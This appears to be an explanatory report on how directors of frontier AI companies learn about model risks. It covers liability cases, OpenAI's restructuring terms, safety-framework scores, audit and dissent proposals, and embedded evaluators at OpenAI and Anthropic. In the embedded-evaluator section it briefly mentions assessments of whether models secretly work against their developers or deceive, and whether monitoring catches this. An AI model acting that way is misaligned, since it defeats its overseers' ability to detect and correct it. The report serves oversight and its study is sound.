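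A 2022 decision about SolarWinds shows how little a board may have to do to avoid liability. Hackers had broken into the company's software and used it to reach government agencies and businesses. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack became public. The board had given responsibility for cybersecurity to two committees, and one of them had received a briefing. The judge, Sam Glasscock, thought the committees had reported poorly to the full board, but he saw no bad faith and dismissed the case. A safety committee that meets once and hears one presentation might protect an AI company's directors from liability even if they learn little from it.

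SolarWinds also had not clearly broken any law. Delaware judges rarely hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk, and claims are stronger when a company has violated rules meant to protect people, as in the food and aviation cases. The new state laws may therefore matter beyond their fines. If directors knowingly let their company ignore SB 53, shareholders could argue that the directors failed to oversee legal compliance, and the damages could be far more than $1 million.

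Shareholders also need evidence of what directors knew. Boeing's shareholders obtained internal records before suing. In 2025 Delaware limited requests for company records mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. A director who questioned a launch therefore has good reason to make sure the minutes include the question and the answer.

Shareholders have brought oversight claims against the leaders of at least one company that builds frontier models, but not over its models. Current and former leaders of Meta, including Zuckerberg, went on trial in Delaware in July 2025 over Facebook's handling of users' privacy. They settled on the second day for $190 million, a sum disclosed later. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about the safety of a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic have been privately held for most of their history, so they have had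 fewer outside shareholders who might sue. People harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of claim unless they own shares.

### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

OpenAI's directors have additional obligations because the company began as a charity. When it restructured in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general who supervise charities, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California. They agreed not to oppose the plan, on terms that included several about safety.

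The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the business, and the Safety and Security Committee remained a committee of the Foundation's board. The committee can require the business to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. When directors of the business decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

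The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business. He can attend the business's board meetings and receive the AI safety information its directors get, so he doesn't have to ask the chief executive for each document. But his access depends partly on what management tells those directors. If executives left a failed test out of the board papers, as Boeing's managers left out safety complaints, Kolter might not see it either.

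The Associated Press (AP) reported in November 2025 that the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI can no longer remove those powers without answering to two state officials. Kolter told the AP that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

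## Which further reporting rules are proposed, and would they work?

The law guarantees directors little information, so what they learn about a model depends mostly on their own company's rules. Most companies' rules also guarantee them little.

### How companies' reporting rules score

For SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for a framework that didn't mention the practice to 100% for one that described an exemplary version. One criterion is how the company reports risk to senior management and the board. In the main text, they discuss seven companies' scores on this criterion,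 including those of G42 (United Arab Emirates), Naver (South Korea) and Cohere (Canada).

| Company | Reporting to senior management and board | Internal audit | Board risk committee | All governance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| G42 | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 38% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 10% or less | 21% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 90% | 18% |
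| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 7% |

A company can score well on reporting without its directors seeing the results. OpenAI earned its 75% because staff write a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, but directors still have to ask for them. At Naver, the board or risk committee makes the final decision, but the company's framework describes almost no regular reports to inform it.

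The scores cover only what companies have written, so a company with good habits and a short framework would score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. It scored Anthropic on the May 2025 version of its policy, before the rewrite of February 2026. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve on each point would score 75%, so the low scores don't come from a lack of good models to copy.

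Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four, including xAI, failed. But three of the four indicators in this category concern whistleblowing, so Anthropic's B is weak evidence about whether test results reach its directors.

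### An internal audit function

One proposal is for frontier AI companies to set up an internal audit team, which checks other employees' work on behalf of the board. The team doesn't test or launch models itself, and its head, the chief audit executive, answers to the directors. Most banks and listed companies already have such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices a company would face and credits the researcher Jonas Schuett as one of the first to make the proposal.

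Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' platforms for almost a year, and auditors could have caught this. An auditor with a list of every platform could have sent a dangerous test request through each one and seen which requests got through. Checking a sample would take less work but be less reliable. If one of 20 platforms has no filter, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 50% chance of finding it.

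The first choice is what to audit. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels:

| What auditors check | Examples | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, refusals | Quickly | High | High |
| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Fairly slowly | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Release decisions, overrides, escalation | Slowly | Low | Low |

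The company must also decide who does the auditing. Showing secrets to its own staff is safer, but an outside firm is more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, where a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year could miss three releases. The company might check its release rules yearly and its filters continuously.

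The company decides what auditors may see. Policies and organisation charts are easy to share but prove little. Interviews, incident records, logs and code are much better evidence, but leaking them would do more damage. A company can reduce this risk by letting auditors read the most sensitive material only on its own computers, or for a limited time.

Auditors cost money and slow people down, and few of them understand frontier models. Schuett also questioned how independent they could be in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Even an independent auditor can't force anyone to act. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in February 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson lost £827 million. Its internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he stop running both the trading and the office that recorded it at once, but managers hadn't separated the two jobs.

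An AI company would probably do best to start with an audit of the systems around its models. Ordinary technology auditors can do much of that work, and several of the failures that surfaced in 2026 were in monitoring and filters. Directors wouldn't learn from such an audit whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### A head of safety with direct access to directors

One proposed rule would give the head of safety direct access to the board, through regular meetings with the directors without the chief executive present. Without that access, a head of safety who loses an argument with the chief executive may have nowhere else to take it. One of OpenAI's former directors heard in a hallway about an unapproved test of GPT-4. Regular meetings would have given the directors a set time to ask about such tests.

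The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, because it is unclear who at the company could halt a release independently of its leaders. SaferAI scored twelve companies on whether they have such an officer. Eight got 0%, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored above 25%.

In 2015 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, wrote that a bank's chief risk officer should be able to meet the board without executives present. It also said that the board should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, and that the bank should tell the public if the officer is removed. No one appears to have proposed rules this specific for AI companies.

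There is some evidence that the arrangement helps banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its risk officer was among its best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2007–08 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days.

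In their 2012 paper *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profitability in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

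Neither study proves that the reporting line caused the better results, since a cautious bank may both empower its risk officer and make safer loans. In a third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found by contrast that among 157 large banks, those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of the risky new derivatives. They suggest that the risk officers wanted to raise returns as well as control risk, and that other managers became less careful about risk once somebody else was responsible for it.

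Banking also differs from AI in other ways that may keep the results from carrying over. Banks bear many of the losses they cause, often within a few years, so researchers can compare how dozens of banks fared. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company, and there may never be enough cases to compare. Risk officers at banks also had long records of past losses to work from and regulators who could support them.

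The bank studies support giving a safety head independence and access more than they support creating the job title. Private meetings with the board are easy to arrange, but a chief executive might respond by telling the safety head less. A chief executive might also try to remove the safety head, so it matters that the board must approve any dismissal. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer to another job in 2007, a year before the bank failed.

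### Sending directors the safety team's own words

One proposed rule would have the safety team send its report to executives and directors at the same time. Executives could attach comments but not change the text. At Google in 2023, this rule would have kept two reviewers' reported recommendation to block Bard in the report, whether or not they were right about the risks.

No one appears to have proposed this for AI companies' internal reports. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies for a similar promise about outside evaluators, that the company will let them write their reports independently and won't suppress those reports. All twelve scored 0%.

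Directors would have more to read, though a one-page limit on the main text would help. The more serious objection is that a chief executive who can't edit the report on Larch may instead pressure the team while it is writing. The rule therefore works best when the board also controls the safety head's job and testers can attach their own note.

### Written reasons for rejecting advice

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would prevent a chief executive from ignoring the group's warnings. But OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, so the chief executive would then have a strong reason to choose agreeable ones.

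A milder rule would let executives reject advice if they sent a written explanation to the board and the people who gave the advice. OpenAI's directors would no longer have to ask for rejected recommendations, and writing the explanation would take an executive perhaps an hour. No source seems to have proposed this rule for AI companies. Lawyers might object that a court could later read the explanation, and some executives would write the same empty sentence every time. Directors could spot the repetition by reading several explanations together.

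NASA has tried a stronger version. After the Columbia accident, the investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's safety requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, so that its engineers had no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists. In 2006 NASA moved much of the work to its field centres. Engineers who disagree with a decision can now appeal level by level to the head of NASA.

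The new system faced a difficult case in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off parts of its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, because if foam damaged it, the crew could shelter in the space station. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but accepted the decision because of that refuge. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

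The safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right. But he knew exactly what he was rejecting and everyone could see his reasons, and neither was true of the officials who approved Challenger's last flight.

The 22 safe shuttle flights after Columbia are weak evidence that NASA's reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two in three chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved. NASA also redesigned the tank and inspected the heat shield in orbit, so no one can say how much the new authority contributed. An AI company would find that authority harder to copy, because its engineers have few settled technical requirements to enforce and its rivals may not wait for them to resolve disagreements.

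### Deadlines and protection for dissent

A deadline rule would automatically send unanswered warnings to more senior people. For example, a tester's serious concern would go to the chief executive if nobody answered it within three days, and to the board's safety committee after a week. Such a rule might have brought the emails about monitoring to OpenAI's directors months before the attack on Hugging Face.

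The published deadlines for AI companies mostly concern reports to governments, and no one appears to have proposed a timetable for warnings inside a company. Such a timetable could send directors too many minor complaints. The company would need to limit the rule to concerns that could change a decision, and let the person raising a concern judge whether it qualifies.

The proposals for protecting dissenters are more developed. In a 2024 open letter, current and former AI company employees asked companies to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people for criticism. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, partly because Anthropic promises to protect people who report violations of its policy. The Future of Life Institute wants Meta to strengthen its protections,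 and says the company has enforced an agreement that bars criticism.

Companies worry that staff could use these protections as cover for leaks. OpenAI said it dismissed three researchers in October for breaking its information rules. A reporting channel that goes no further than the board partly addresses this worry, since directors are already entitled to the company's secrets.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a procedure for staff who disagree with its technical decisions. An employee first tries to settle the matter informally and then submits a "differing professional opinion" in writing. A senior manager appoints a panel of three, including one person from a list the employee proposes. The panel reports to the manager, who makes and explains the decision, and the employee can appeal. The NRC aims to decide within 120 days. Under a related procedure,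 staff who help prepare a document can refuse to endorse it, and their objection and the reply go into the record.

In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the first procedure to argue that the reactors should shut down until their operator showed that they could withstand the shaking from newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a reasoned answer from people outside his chain of command, but it took more than a year, and the plant ran throughout.

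That pace wouldn't suit an AI company. Even the 120-day target is longer than the 110 days between major models, so a dissenter could win the argument after the next model is released. NRC employees also have more legal protection because they are civil servants, while most AI researchers can lose their jobs much more easily. Even so, the NRC hasn't removed the fear of speaking up. In a study it published in 2018, some employees who had raised concerns said they had suffered for it.

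An AI company could keep the panel, including the member chosen from the dissenter's own list, but cut its time to a week. That is enough time to decide whether a launch should wait, though not to rerun months of tests.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

All the rules so far depend on the company's employees. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company and can look for things that nobody put in a report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reasons for using them. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, but incidents like the Hugging Face attack happen earlier in development. Testers also can't tell from a finished model whether the company monitors every internal use of it.

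Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". In November OpenAI set out its first four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented them partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord.

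| Assessor | What it will examine | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | A few models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |
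| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A place inside OpenAI for its researchers, who use Goodfire's own software |

The terms of embedded evaluations vary a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff.

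Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can read the report before publication and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests that OpenAI refused.

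Apollo will publish two reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the four agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before it publishes anything based on conversations with employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

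Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The terms most useful to directors are in the Transluce agreement. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute over access directly to the committee. The directors will therefore have at least one document about OpenAI's safety tests that the company's executives did not write or edit.

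### Does this meet Altman's promise?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, which may deter employees with serious concerns from getting in touch.

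Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides too much of what the assessors examine and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI also admits that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what internal auditors would do.

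OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. This is a fair defence of a voluntary pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access, which the pilot does not provide, though it might lead to it.

### How Anthropic compares

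Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

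METR may also describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removals, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. But METR is the only organisation with this much freedom. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

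It is not yet clear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement and was heavily redacted, though METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that this work was separate from the embedded programme. The first report under the new terms will be a better test of how much is redacted.

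Six people may also be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave something important unread. He would still rather have them than not, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable.

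Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal powers and the support of a team, but they can still get too close to the people they supervise. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors often deferred to the banks. METR's staff have no legal powers, and Anthropic can end their access. If it did, or if their reports became steadily less critical, the directors should ask METR why before they ask management.
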